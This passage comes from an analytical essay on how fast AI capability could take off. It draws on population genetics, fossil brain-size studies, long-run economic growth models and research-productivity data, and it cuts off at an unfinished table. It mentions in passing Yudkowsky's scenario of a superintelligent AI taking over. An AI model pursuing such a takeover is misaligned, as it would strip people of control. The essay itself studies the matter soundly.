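Population genetics, the mathematics of how genes spread, gives a more exact limit on how far returns could have fallen. A new mutation starts in one individual, and chance usually eliminates it even if it helps. Suppose its carriers leave on average 1 + s offspring for every one that other individuals leave. The mutation then has a probability of about 2s of spreading to the whole population, which is called fixation. When fixation happens, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size.

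Yudkowsky calculates how long a mutation with a 3% advantage would take to spread through a whole population of 500,000. The number of generations is twice the natural logarithm of the population size divided by the advantage, or 2 × 13.12/0.03 = 875. At 25 years per generation, that is about 22,000 years. Such a mutation disappears 94 times out of 100 before spreading that far. Population size matters little because only its logarithm enters the formula. With 10,000 individuals, the spread would still take 614 generations.

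The size of the advantage, s, matters much more. If s drops to 0.3%, fixation takes 8,750 generations and its probability falls to 0.6%. If useful mutations still arise as often, a tenth as many become fixed and each adds a tenth as much, so fitness rises a hundred times more slowly. A tenfold fall in the benefit of each mutation should therefore make evolution appear to almost stop.

Many mutations can spread at the same time, but some help only once others are common. The 1.8 million years after *Homo erectus* appeared contain about 72,000 generations, enough for 82 such steps in sequence if each gives a 3% advantage, but only eight if each gives 0.3%. Evolution therefore had time for a great many separate adjustments but not for long chains of dependent ones, which also explains why strong selection could still leave us with what looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain.

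However, the limit applies to fitness, whereas a forecast about AI depends on gains in intelligence. A mutation that adds very little intelligence can still have a large s if small differences in intelligence decide who mates. Yudkowsky concedes this for runaway sexual selection, in which everyone pursues whoever seems smartest, even by a slight margin. Culture could have a similar effect, since being a slightly better learner increases fitness more when there is more to learn. In either case, the intelligence gained per mutation could fall while the fitness gained did not. The formulas rule out a collapse in the fitness value of mutations but don't determine how much intelligence each one added.

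### Brain volume over three million years

Brains rarely fossilise, so researchers measure endocranial volume, the space inside the braincase. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combines fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 specimens covering 3.2 million years. A straight line fitted to the natural logarithm of volume rises by 0.416 per million years, which is exponential growth of about 52% per million years, or a doubling every 1.7 million years.

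When Gingerich grouped the fossils into periods of 100,000 years, roughly the precision of their dates, he found four phases. Brain size stayed about the same from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million, stayed level again until 0.7 million, and then rose until about 10,000 years ago. The two rises can't be distinguished from a random walk if the periods are 50,000 years long, and neither can the two level stretches if the periods are 200,000 years long. Whether brain growth appears smooth therefore depends partly on the length of the periods.

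Du and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, found a more gradual increase in brain size across hominins as a group. They attributed 64% or 88% of it to change within lineages, depending on how many species one recognises, and the rest to larger-brained species appearing and smaller-brained ones dying out. Their sample was 94 fossils from 13 species, none less than half a million years old, according to the University of Stirling's *Brain size of human ancestors evolved gradually over three million years* (2018).

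*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest data set, 285 skulls spanning about seven million years. The team accounted for body mass and for how the species are related, and found that brains grew within species, faster in later species than in earlier ones and fastest in Neanderthals. Body mass was missing for 184 of the skulls, so the team filled in plausible values at random and repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data.

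None of these studies finds the long slowdown that steeply diminishing returns would produce, and the largest finds acceleration. Yudkowsky's description of the curve has held up fairly well on this point, but his account of the process behind it has held up less well. His 2008 argument treats natural selection as a constant input and infers the returns from the output. Püschel and colleagues reject a single constant pressure towards larger brains, because the trend differs from species to species.

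In *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, Hubbe and Harvati (2026) arranged 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls into eight groups and tested six models of how one group might have led to the next. For the main change in braincase shape on the way to *Homo sapiens*, random drift received 96% of the statistical support and gradual directional selection under 4%. For braincase size, a model in which selection holds a trait in place had the most support. They suggest that brains expanded when constraints relaxed, for instance when cooking and meat supplied more energy.

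One weakness of their test is that it penalises complicated models, and on the axes with the clearest trends, directional selection fitted best before the penalty. The test also covers only eight groups, and its measurements come from the outside of the skull. Still, if selection wasn't steadily favouring larger brains, we can't divide brain growth by time and call the result a return on selection.

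*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes a model in which a large brain evolves without selection favouring it directly, despite the energy it uses. Each simulated female divides her energy among brain, reproductive and other tissue, and uses skills stored in the brain to obtain more energy. Selection acts only on fertility, but the way the body develops ties fertility to brain size, so the brain grows as a by-product. With suitable settings, the model reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of six *Homo* species. However, some of those settings were chosen to fit the sizes, and Neanderthals in the model reach full brain size far too early, so it shows only that the by-product explanation is possible. That possibility still weakens the energy argument, which assumes that selection favoured each increase in brain size only if its benefits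 outweighed the energy it required.

Gingerich's data give another reason for caution about timing. He infers that brain size typically shifted by about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, much as traits do in living species. Over 3.2 million years, it rose by about 13 standard deviations. If the typical shifts had all gone in the same direction, they would have produced that rise in under ninety generations, or about 2,200 years. So a shortage of variation in size can't explain why the rise took so long. Yudkowsky makes the related point that organs can change size quickly under strong selection, and infers that most of the difference between us and *Australopithecus* lies in better brain design. If so, the skulls mostly record the growth in size, which was the easy part of the change.

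### What brain volume stands for

Brain volume is at best a rough guide to intelligence. It has some value in comparisons between species because those with larger brains tend to have more neurons. Among humans, Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and measured IQ, and he remarks that the mathematician John von Neumann did not need a brain even twice the normal size.

Some of the rise in raw brain volume simply accompanied bigger bodies. *Competing models of hominin body size evolution* (Gardner, Püschel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 386 specimens, found a marked increase in body mass in later *Homo*. Correcting for body size changes the shape of the brain-size curve. According to *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026), australopithecines had ordinary primate brains for their size, and relative brain size turned sharply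 upwards with early *Homo*, about 2.5 million years ago. The usual ratio of actual to expected brain size can seriously mislead, according to the same study.

Large-brained animals are the clearest objection to inferring capability from brain volume. Elephants and whales have bigger brains than humans. One reader of *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* pointed out that bottlenose dolphins have about twice the brain volume of other dolphins, and roughly as much as humans, but aren't vastly more capable than their relatives. The reader was responding to another of Yudkowsky's slogans, which compares humans, with only four times the brain of a chimpanzee, to an AI that suddenly acquires a thousand times as much hardware. The dolphins are good evidence against expecting much from hardware alone, but they don't bear on Yudkowsky's main claim, which is about design.

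*Homo naledi* had a small brain but lived at the same time as larger-brained humans, and *Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene* (2025) argues that it shared some of their complex behaviour. If so, the brain's organisation matters a great deal, and fossils preserve little of it. Brain volume could therefore have grown smoothly while ability grew unevenly, or the reverse.

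### Stronger selection on brains

Selection on brains probably became stronger as hominins came to depend more on intelligence. Intelligence is more likely to decide a contest between two humans than one between two scorpions, where armour may matter more. A steady rise in brain size could therefore hide diminishing returns, with each equal improvement requiring more selection than the last. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that selection on brains was a thousand times as strong after *Homo erectus* as before, so that brain evolution since then took as much selection as all earlier brain evolution since the first multicellular animals.

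He replies that brain size rose only somewhat faster than linearly, so stronger selection can explain the acceleration while returns stay constant. He adds that however strong overall selection became, each mutation still needed a respectable advantage to spread. He applies this second point even to a claim that human genes have changed a hundred times faster since farming began. He concludes that if a huge amount of selection did go into human brains, it must have produced a huge improvement.

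The second reply works as far as fitness is concerned, but it means he has to give up the slogan about chimpanzees, which was meant to show that a small change in design produced a large gain in power. If the change took a thousand times the usual selection, it was not small in the relevant sense, and the gain in power per unit of selection was not especially large. The evidence can support a modest gain from a modest amount of selection or a large gain from a large amount, but not a large gain from a small amount unless someone can show that selection stayed weak.

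### Culture as the source of human power

Humans have been to the Moon and chimpanzees have not, but no human got there by individual cleverness. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and can pass on what they learn. If most of our power comes from accumulated knowledge, the gap between the species is weak evidence of what a better brain can do. The gap might instead reflect a one-time gain from crossing the threshold at which knowledge starts to accumulate. An AI trained on human writing would start with that gain and could not get it a second time.

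Yudkowsky argues both sides of this objection. Chimpanzees able to transfer skills directly would probably still never understand linear algebra, so culture needs a suitable brain. Humans may be barely over the threshold for accumulating knowledge. We pass it on slowly through speech and writing, whereas AIs might copy complete skills from one to another. On the other hand, going from no accumulation to a little might matter much more than going from a little to a lot. But a single threshold does not explain the enormous gains that followed printing, which came long after speech and writing. Yudkowsky concludes that he is willing to believe there were thresholds in the past, but is very sceptical that there are none ahead.

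Recent prehistory favours the cultural explanation. In Gingerich's series, brains became slightly smaller in the ten thousand years after the last ice age, the same period in which people developed farming, cities and science. Growth in brain volume therefore did not cause those advances. Better brains might still add a lot of capability, but we can't measure how much from the difference between human and chimpanzee achievements, because we don't know how much of that difference is due to brain design and how much to culture.

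### Evidence that only survivors can collect

Observers can find themselves only on planets where intelligence evolved. Intelligence may almost never evolve, and Earth's smooth path to it may have been very lucky. In *How hard is artificial intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined this objection to the broader argument that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to. They concluded that the objection loses some or all of its force, depending on disputed questions about how to reason from one's own existence.

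Yudkowsky illustrates the relevant mathematics with many lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks. Each lock takes far longer than that on average, so the few who succeed must be lucky on all five. They will have spent about the same time on each lock, even if one normally takes ten hours and another a hundred, so their times are no guide to which lock was hardest.

Evolution may have faced several such hard steps. On surviving planets they should be spread roughly evenly through the planet's history, so one is unlikely to fall in the last few million years. With five hard steps in 4.5 billion years, the chance that a given step took five million years or less is about 0.6%. The chance rises to about 5% for fifty million years, which is Yudkowsky's figure for the time from mouse-like ancestors to humans. He infers that any hard step came earlier, and that intelligence rose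 from chimpanzee level to ours about as smoothly as it appears to have.

In slides hosted by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published Yudkowsky's report), Carl Shulman points out that octopuses, crows and elephants all became fairly clever after evolving from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. Intelligence may be easy to evolve, or that ancestor's nervous system may have happened to be unusually easy to extend, and we exist to notice only because it was. If the second explanation is right, evolution made smooth progress because it started from one lucky design, and engineers who started from a different design would have no reason to expect the same progress. The fossil record can't show which explanation is right.

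### From selection to engineering, and from eras to years

Yudkowsky applies the evolutionary evidence to AI by arguing that engineers can do whatever selection can and more. Selection almost never produces a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is useless, while a person can picture the finished object and work back from it. So engineers should not get stuck where selection kept making progress. This argument plausibly limits how hard the problem is, but, as Yudkowsky admits, it doesn't determine how the engineers' rate of progress would change along the way. The steps up to *Homo erectus* might be vastly easier for engineers than for evolution, and the remaining steps only a little easier.

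He finds this improbable. If engineers needed eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished to see them take another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to modern humans. He also compares human intelligence to a thin layer of icing on the chimpanzee cake. This comparison assumes that engineers would build intelligence on the same foundation as evolution did. Chess programs passed the best humans by methods that carry over to little else, and he allows that similarly narrow methods might produce other abilities at the level of *Homo erectus*.

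The example is useful because the fossil argument rarely gives estimates in years. Complex animals appeared about 550 million years ago, and the last step took 1.8 million years. If engineering time is proportional to evolutionary time, and everything before the last step takes eighty years, the last step takes about three months. If engineering time is instead proportional to the total amount of selection, and selection on brains was ten times as strong during the last step, that step takes 2.6 years. If selection was a hundred times as strong, it takes 26 years. Yudkowsky's own discussion allows for factors at least this large.

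Even these figures describe how intelligence rose to the human level, whereas a takeoff starts at that level and continues above it. No fossil comes from a species more intelligent than ours, so extending the trend upwards requires assuming that difficulty doesn't rise soon after the human level. That is a reasonable default, since nothing known about brains makes ours a natural stopping point, but it doesn't establish how long a takeoff would last. Non-diminishing returns bear only on the exponent in the growth equation, and evolution's pace, with a useful mutation taking some 22,000 years to spread, is no guide to the starting rate.

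## Long-run growth of population and the world economy

Over the last ten thousand years, the human population rose from about four million to more than eight billion, and world output rose even faster. Yudkowsky treated this period as an experiment in which brains stayed fixed. Economists have fitted growth laws to this record and published estimates of the feedback exponent, which cannot be estimated from fossils. However, people did the research in this feedback loop, so the estimates apply to AI only if AI would take their place.

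### More people, more inventors

Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand people use it or a billion. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone can use what each of them invents. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combines this idea with Thomas Malthus's assumption that technology limits population. Under this assumption, better farming feeds more people, and their number grows until income per head falls back to its old level.

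If each person has the same chance of inventing something, technology grows at a rate proportional to the population. If technology also limits the population, then the population's growth rate must be proportional to its size. This gives dN/dt = kN², where N is the population, which is the growth equation with an exponent of 2. If technology had advanced at a pace independent of population, the population would have grown exponentially.

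Kremer tested this on 37 estimates of world population, the earliest for one million BC. Population growth was about half a percentage point a year faster for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed close to the origin, as the model requires. The slope was almost the same when he dropped the estimates from before 200 BC.

Kremer also used a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions. By 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. The Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculated a 1 in 120 chance that the regions would rank in the same order by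 technology as by land area through luck alone. Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size, such as in which plants and animals people could domesticate. Still, this evidence doesn't depend on estimates of prehistoric growth rates.

Kremer considered whether technology might have sped up its own growth independently of population. This explanation fits the early record only if a doubling of technology makes technological growth eight times as fast, and nothing like that happened in the twentieth century. Past acceleration therefore seems to have depended on a growing number of human researchers.

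### The doomsday forecast for November 2026

In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a similar law to two thousand years of population estimates in *Doomsday*. In their equation, population is roughly inversely proportional to the time remaining before Friday, 13 November 2026, when it becomes infinite. Kremer presumes that they were joking about the conclusion, but the fit was good. On that day last month, the population was a little over eight billion.

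The population growth rate departed from the curve about three decades before the population total fell below it. According to Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had since fallen by half. The total was still ahead of the curve in 1987, when Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. It dropped below the curve only around 2000, according to *End of the world in 2026?*. By then the formula required growth of nearly 4% a year.

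Kremer's model explains the failure. Extra income helps more children survive when people are poor, but people tend to have fewer children as they get richer. As long as technology improved slowly, population growth absorbed the gains. Once technology improved faster than population could grow, income per head rose, eventually far enough for birth rates to fall. Women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. By then, more output no longer led to more people and, through them, more inventors.

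Von Foerster and his colleagues did not include income in their equation, and they could not have learned that they needed it from two thousand years of data on mostly poor societies. Anyone who extends an old growth curve into a period when AI systems do research also risks omitting a variable that matters, whether they use the curve to predict a slow takeoff or a fast one.

### Several growth modes or one accelerating curve

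For recent centuries, output is a better measure of humanity's productive ability than population. DeLong (1998) estimated world output back to one million BC from population figures and a rule linking population growth to income. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Robin Hanson, 1998) revised the prehistoric part of the series and found that the series could be described as a few periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before.

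In Hanson's preferred fit, from the 2000 revision, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years and the farming economy every 909. The industrial economy is still speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. Each transition made growth roughly 150 to 240 times as fast. If another transition speeds up growth by as much, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The final version of the paper, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, gives about two weeks or less. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expected the economy to be doubling about every month within the next century, after a transition of ten years or less. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he proposed machine intelligence as the technology that could cause such a transition.

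These figures are precise because they rest on only three earlier transitions, one of which is the change from growth in animal brains to growth in the number of hunters. They also depend on treating the industrial revolution as a single transition. Hanson's other fit, a simple sum of exponentials, splits it into two smaller steps, and the same reasoning then gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Dividing up the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries differently thus changes the forecast from about two weeks to as much as four years. The preferred fit also implies that the doubling time should by now be falling from about 15 years towards 6.3, but world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

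David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) instead fits one continuous law to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He lets random shocks disturb growth at every moment, so the equation produces a range of possible histories rather than one smooth curve. In one simulated history the economy explodes by 3000 BC, and in others it has not exploded by AD 5000.

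Roodman estimates the exponent at 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05, clearly above the exponential case. Most of the real observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When the equation is run forward from 2019, output almost always becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest and could speed up enormously or collapse.

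He checked the curve's fit by refitting the equation at each date using only earlier data. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, and all four observations since 1990 were low. The industrial revolution was thus more abrupt than the earlier trend implied, and recent growth has been slower. The median forecast date for the explosion was 2031 using data up to 2000, and moved to 2047 when nineteen more years of data were added.

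### The quality of the ancient figures

Kremer, Hanson and Roodman all found that growth accelerated, but their findings aren't fully independent because they rely on the same population estimates for most of the period since 10,000 BC. The estimates come from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. The atlas draws on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses for the centuries after 200 BC, and on archaeology and anthropology for earlier times. McEvedy and Jones wrote that they had not often "just pulled numbers out of the sky."

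The output figures for years before 1500 add little independent information. Roodman assumes an income of $400 a year per person in 10,000 BC and, between the few dates with published estimates, lets income rise and fall with population. His series therefore shows income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think Europeans who survived the Black Death became better off. DeLong still describes his own long-run numbers as extremely rough guesses in *WEEK 2* (2026), a set of course notes.

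Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, used these datasets and newer archaeological ones to test the hypothesis that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He found very little support for it. Growth clearly increased around the industrial revolution, but the evidence for a steady increase before that is too poor to be convincing.

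Kremer's own population table looks closer to Hanson's description than to a smooth hyperbola, with a jump in the growth rate when farming spread, a long plateau, and another jump with industry. In the table, population grew by 0.080% a year from 4000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.073% from then until 1600. So growth did not speed up for more than five thousand years, while the population rose from 7 million to 545 million. Under Kremer's law, growth should have become dozens of times faster. The rates Kremer reports, 0.037% before AD 1 and 0.073% after, look like acceleration only because the first period starts in 10,000 BC.

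Roodman replied in a comment on Garfinkel's post that strict proportionality is the wrong thing to test. Any exponent above 1 gives accelerating growth and eventually a singularity, and his own estimate is 1.55, well short of Kremer's 2. The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't make the ancient data more reliable. Roodman tested for errors in those data by raising or lowering all the early figures together, and the median date moved only between 2043 and 2050. That test covers a general over- or underestimate, but not the possibility that growth before 1700 had a different shape.

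### Steady growth since 1900

The most recent data are the best, and they show no acceleration. In the richest countries, output per head has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, according to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, and if anything, growth has slowed recently. One reader of Paul Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* pointed out that the world economy had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6% a year to about 3.5%. The reader thought this was unprecedented and took it as weak evidence that the fastest growth has already happened.

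Roodman finds the steady growth harder to explain than the acceleration. In standard growth models where output feeds back into every input, including technology and population, growth almost never settles at a constant positive rate. Economists usually get constant growth by assuming that one input grows steadily for reasons outside the model. Population is the natural candidate, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per head kept climbing. He therefore can't rule out that the century of steady growth is a temporary departure from a longer acceleration.

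More output once supported more people, whose ideas raised output further. Open Philanthropy dates the break in this loop to about 1880, after which richer societies had fewer children. AI could close the loop again, because more output would pay for more computers to run more AI researchers, whose ideas would raise output further. A comment on *1960 The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, an essay about von Foerster's curve, similarly argues that human population would no longer be the limit because AI systems can copy themselves. The Open Philanthropy report concludes that sufficiently advanced AI could plausibly push world economic growth above 30% a year this century.

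Kremer's numbers give a rough idea of how strong such feedback might be. He combined the long population record with modern growth rates and solved for the two parameters in Jones's equation for ideas, which in the notation used earlier are λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. If the number of AI researchers grew in proportion to technology, the feedback exponent would be 1 + λ − β = 1.6. A thousandfold improvement would then take 82 years at a starting rate of 2% a year, the recent pace of the richest economies, or twenty months at a starting rate of 100% a year. History gives some reason to think the exponent could be above 1, but the starting rate for AI has to be estimated from AI research itself.

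### Why many economists expect gradual change

Charles Jones, whose equation this is, has become one of the main defenders of the view that the economy will respond slowly to AI. In Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he points out that an office computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the US economy has kept growing at about 2% a year.

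His explanation is that production depends on weak links. One failed seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, however well its other parts worked. In the simplest such model, Amdahl's law applies to the whole economy, so the tasks left to people limit output however cheaply machines do the rest. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Automating half of all tasks at no cost would double output, but a thousandfold rise would require automating 99.9% of them, so most of the gain comes from the last few tasks.

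Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, applied a model of this kind to major sectors of the American economy. They estimate that, task by task, the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from workers to machines, which improve faster. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave, automation accounts for about half of past growth. This matters for the forecast because it makes AI a continuation of a process that has gone on for decades without any explosion.

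Jones and Tonetti's projections are mild. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their estimates that AI will make output 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion will become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, where everything improves at the pace of computer chips, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then, because it assumes automation will arrive sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. They disagree mostly about how fast machines will take over the remaining tasks. A model calibrated on past automation can't settle that, since no earlier machine could take over thinking in general.

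Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, treat physical work as the lasting constraint on growth. They divide the economy into intelligence, which AI can expand as fast as computing, and physical capital and labour, which grow much more slowly. In *Intelligence saturation*, a post about the paper, Kording notes that the price of using language models halves about every six months. But if production requires both intelligence and physical inputs, extra intelligence becomes less useful unless the number of factories, vehicles and workers also grows. How soon the benefits level off depends on how easily intelligence can substitute for physical inputs, and we can learn little about that from two centuries of industrial growth.

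FAI's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that models of explosive growth are fragile, because growth eventually slows if returns to accumulating machines and AI workers diminish even slightly. Like the same argument about AI capability, this objection still allows several decades of extremely rapid growth first.

These arguments give good reasons to expect the economy to change more slowly than AI does, but much weaker reasons to expect AI itself to improve slowly. Jones's comparison shows that a technology can improve 100-million-fold with hardly any visible effect on growth, so economic output would be a poor guide to when a takeoff occurs. Weak links would slow the takeoff itself only if they also held back AI research.

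### Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, nevertheless defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling over four years before its first one-year doubling begins. He chose output because he thinks it is a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. He expects weaker AI to raise growth to perhaps 50% a year, probably years before stronger AI can double the economy in a single year.

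The definition fits a world in which growth has sped up gradually, with moderate acceleration before extreme acceleration. On a hyperbola with Roodman's exponent, the four-year doubling ends more than five years before the one-year doubling begins. Any smooth hyperbola with an exponent of 3 or less meets the definition, whatever its starting rate. Hanson's growth modes can fail to meet it. If a new sector that doubled every five weeks appeared beside an economy doubling every fifteen years, output would double within a year without having doubled over the previous four years.

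AI Impacts, a research group, searched the historical series for cases in which output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found the likely cases in the early millennia of farming. Kremer's table also shows population doubling from 7 to 14 million between 4000 and 3000 BC, after not doubling once in the previous six thousand years. By Christiano's standard, then, the transition to farming was abrupt and the industrial revolution was clearly gradual, but the figures for early farming are the least reliable in the record.

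Yudkowsky rejects the test. He has said he expects growth of about 5% a year until a superintelligent AI takes over, in which case the takeover would not show up in output beforehand. The measure can also mislead when AI develops slowly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an AI sector that grows for many years but is too small to affect world output until it is nearly ready to transform the economy. Christiano's definition would count this as a fast takeoff, although it is soft by the definition used here.

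### How long a thousandfold rise would take

The table shows how long world output would take to rise a thousandfold under each growth law fitted to the long record. These times can still be compared with the human-timescale window. Hanson's figures leave out the transition to the new growth mode, which could add as much as ten years.

| Growth law | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|
| Steady growth of 3.5% a year | 200 years |
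| Roodman's curve, without shocks, from 2019 | 28 years |
| Hanson's sum of exponentials, doubling every 4 years | 40 years |
| The same, doubling every year | 10 years |
| The same, doubling every 0.1 or 0.05 years | 12 or 6 months |
| Hanson's preferred fit, doubling every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 3 to 5 months |

On Roodman's curve, the first tenfold gain takes about 21 years, the next takes about six years, and the last takes less than two. On Hanson's preferred fit, takeoff is too short for the window if measured only once the new mode is running, but it may be long enough if the transition is included. None of these laws implies a takeoff lasting only hours or weeks.

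Several growth laws that researchers fitted to this record, without aiming for Yudkowsky's keyhole, fall inside or close to it. Since the keyhole is supposed to be so narrow that ordinary growth laws miss it, this is some evidence against the claim that history has ruled out a soft takeoff. It does not show that the record favours one. All the laws start from an economy that takes years to double, because people had to be born, fed and taught before they could invent anything. An AI that could copy itself in minutes would not have that delay, though it would still need chips to run on.

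## Moore's law and the rising cost of new ideas

Yudkowsky's strongest argument from history also concerns chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In a popular version, computing power doubles every eighteen months. Human engineers kept up this exponential progress for decades, even though their brains never got faster. Engineers who ran on the chips they designed, and sped up along with them, should apparently do far better.

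### Engineers who run on their own chips

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked whether Moore's law means that computing speed doubles every eighteen calendar months or for every eighteen months that engineers spend thinking, experimenting and building. For human engineers, these are the same length of time, so the record fits both versions equally well. Yudkowsky preferred the second because chips improve through engineers' work rather than the passage of time itself.

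On that version, engineers who are themselves software, running on their own latest chips, need half as long for each doubling as for the one before. The total is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 18 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 36 months,

at which point the formula gives infinite speed. Yudkowsky also wrote this as a differential equation. Let y be the time the engineers have experienced and s the speed of their computers, starting at 1. The past record gives s = e^(cy), where c is ln 2 divided by 18 months. For software engineers time passes at the rate s, so dy/dt = e^(cy), and y becomes infinite after 1/c, or 26 months. The equation gives a shorter time than the sum because it lets the engineers speed up continuously. Their first doubling then takes 13 months instead of 18. Real chips come in generations, so the sum is probably the better picture.

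Interruptions matter less in this world than in ours. Yudkowsky imagined human engineers getting stuck in 2020 and needing ten years to find the next doubling. Engineers running as software would also need ten years of their own time, but if they were running 256 times as fast as humans by then, the delay would last two weeks of calendar time. Occasional obstacles would therefore have to be very large to keep a takeoff slow.

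The example requires the factories, robots and even customers to speed up along with the engineers, and it ignores physical limits. Yudkowsky meant it to distinguish engineers using computers from engineers running on them, which people often confuse. Chip designers already used computers in 2008, and some readers thought this made Moore's law self-improving. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if someone gave Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that they could not copy the technology. He guessed that the next doubling might take seventeen months instead of eighteen. One reader objected that nobody could design modern chips on old machines. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real difficulty.

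Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky used the example to challenge anyone who expects rising difficulty to stop such engineers. He argued that any regular difficulty curve that steep would also have kept human engineers' progress slower than exponential. The only alternative would be for chips to become much harder to improve just as AI took over the work, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

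### A workforce that kept growing

The challenge would succeed if the engineers had been a fixed team. Jones's equation for the growth of ideas shows why. Written for the proportional growth rate, it is

(1/A)·dA/dt = δL^λ·A^(−β),

where λ reflects duplicated effort and β rising difficulty. With L constant, A eventually grows as the power 1/β of time, which is slower than any exponential.

If the number of researchers, L, instead grows at a steady rate of n per year, the technology settles into exponential growth at λn/β per year, however large β is. For example, if λ is 1, β is 2, and the number of researchers grows by 7% a year, the technology grows by 3.5% a year for as long as the hiring continues. If machines whose number is proportional to A then take over the research, the feedback exponent is 1 + λ − β = 0, so progress becomes linear and there is no explosion. This answers Yudkowsky's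 challenge as he stated it, because the curve is regular, gives human engineers exponential progress, and requires no coincidence.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, collected data on a range of industries, products and firms. They treated a technology's growth rate as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. If the growth rate stays the same while the number of researchers rises, their average productivity must be falling. To calculate the effective number of researchers, they divided research spending by an estimate of researchers' wages.

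*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* reports that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an Asterisk essay that disputes the paper's conclusion, density grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so productivity per researcher fell by about 7% a year. The essay also reports that yields of major American crops rose by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research devoted to them rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Medicine followed the same pattern. For the economy as a whole, research effort has risen about 20-fold since the 1930s, and productivity has, if anything, grown more slowly.

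The number of chip researchers grew, although their brains stayed the same. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, with λ at 1 and the β that these figures imply, chip density would have risen about 1,100-fold by 2014 instead of 3 million-fold. By the end it would have been doubling every eight years.

### Returns above and below one

Bloom and colleagues summarise a technology's record with a single number, the returns to research, r = λ/β. When the technology and the research effort behind it both grow steadily, r equals the technology's growth rate divided by the effort's, so it can be calculated directly from the record. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this the naive method and consider it good for rough estimates.

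Research effort on chips rose 18-fold over 43 years, or 6.7% a year, while the number of transistors on a chip grew 35% a year. Dividing 35 by 6.7 gives an r of about 5.2, meaning that the number of transistors doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. For the productivity of the whole economy, Erdil and colleagues give an r of about 0.32, or about a third of a doubling.

The table compares these records. Its last two columns assume that λ is 1, so that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. The last column also assumes that AI does all the research and that the number of AI researchers doubles whenever the technology does.

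| Record | Rise in effort | Rise in technology | r | Research per doubling, compared with the one before | Time per doubling with AI researchers, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
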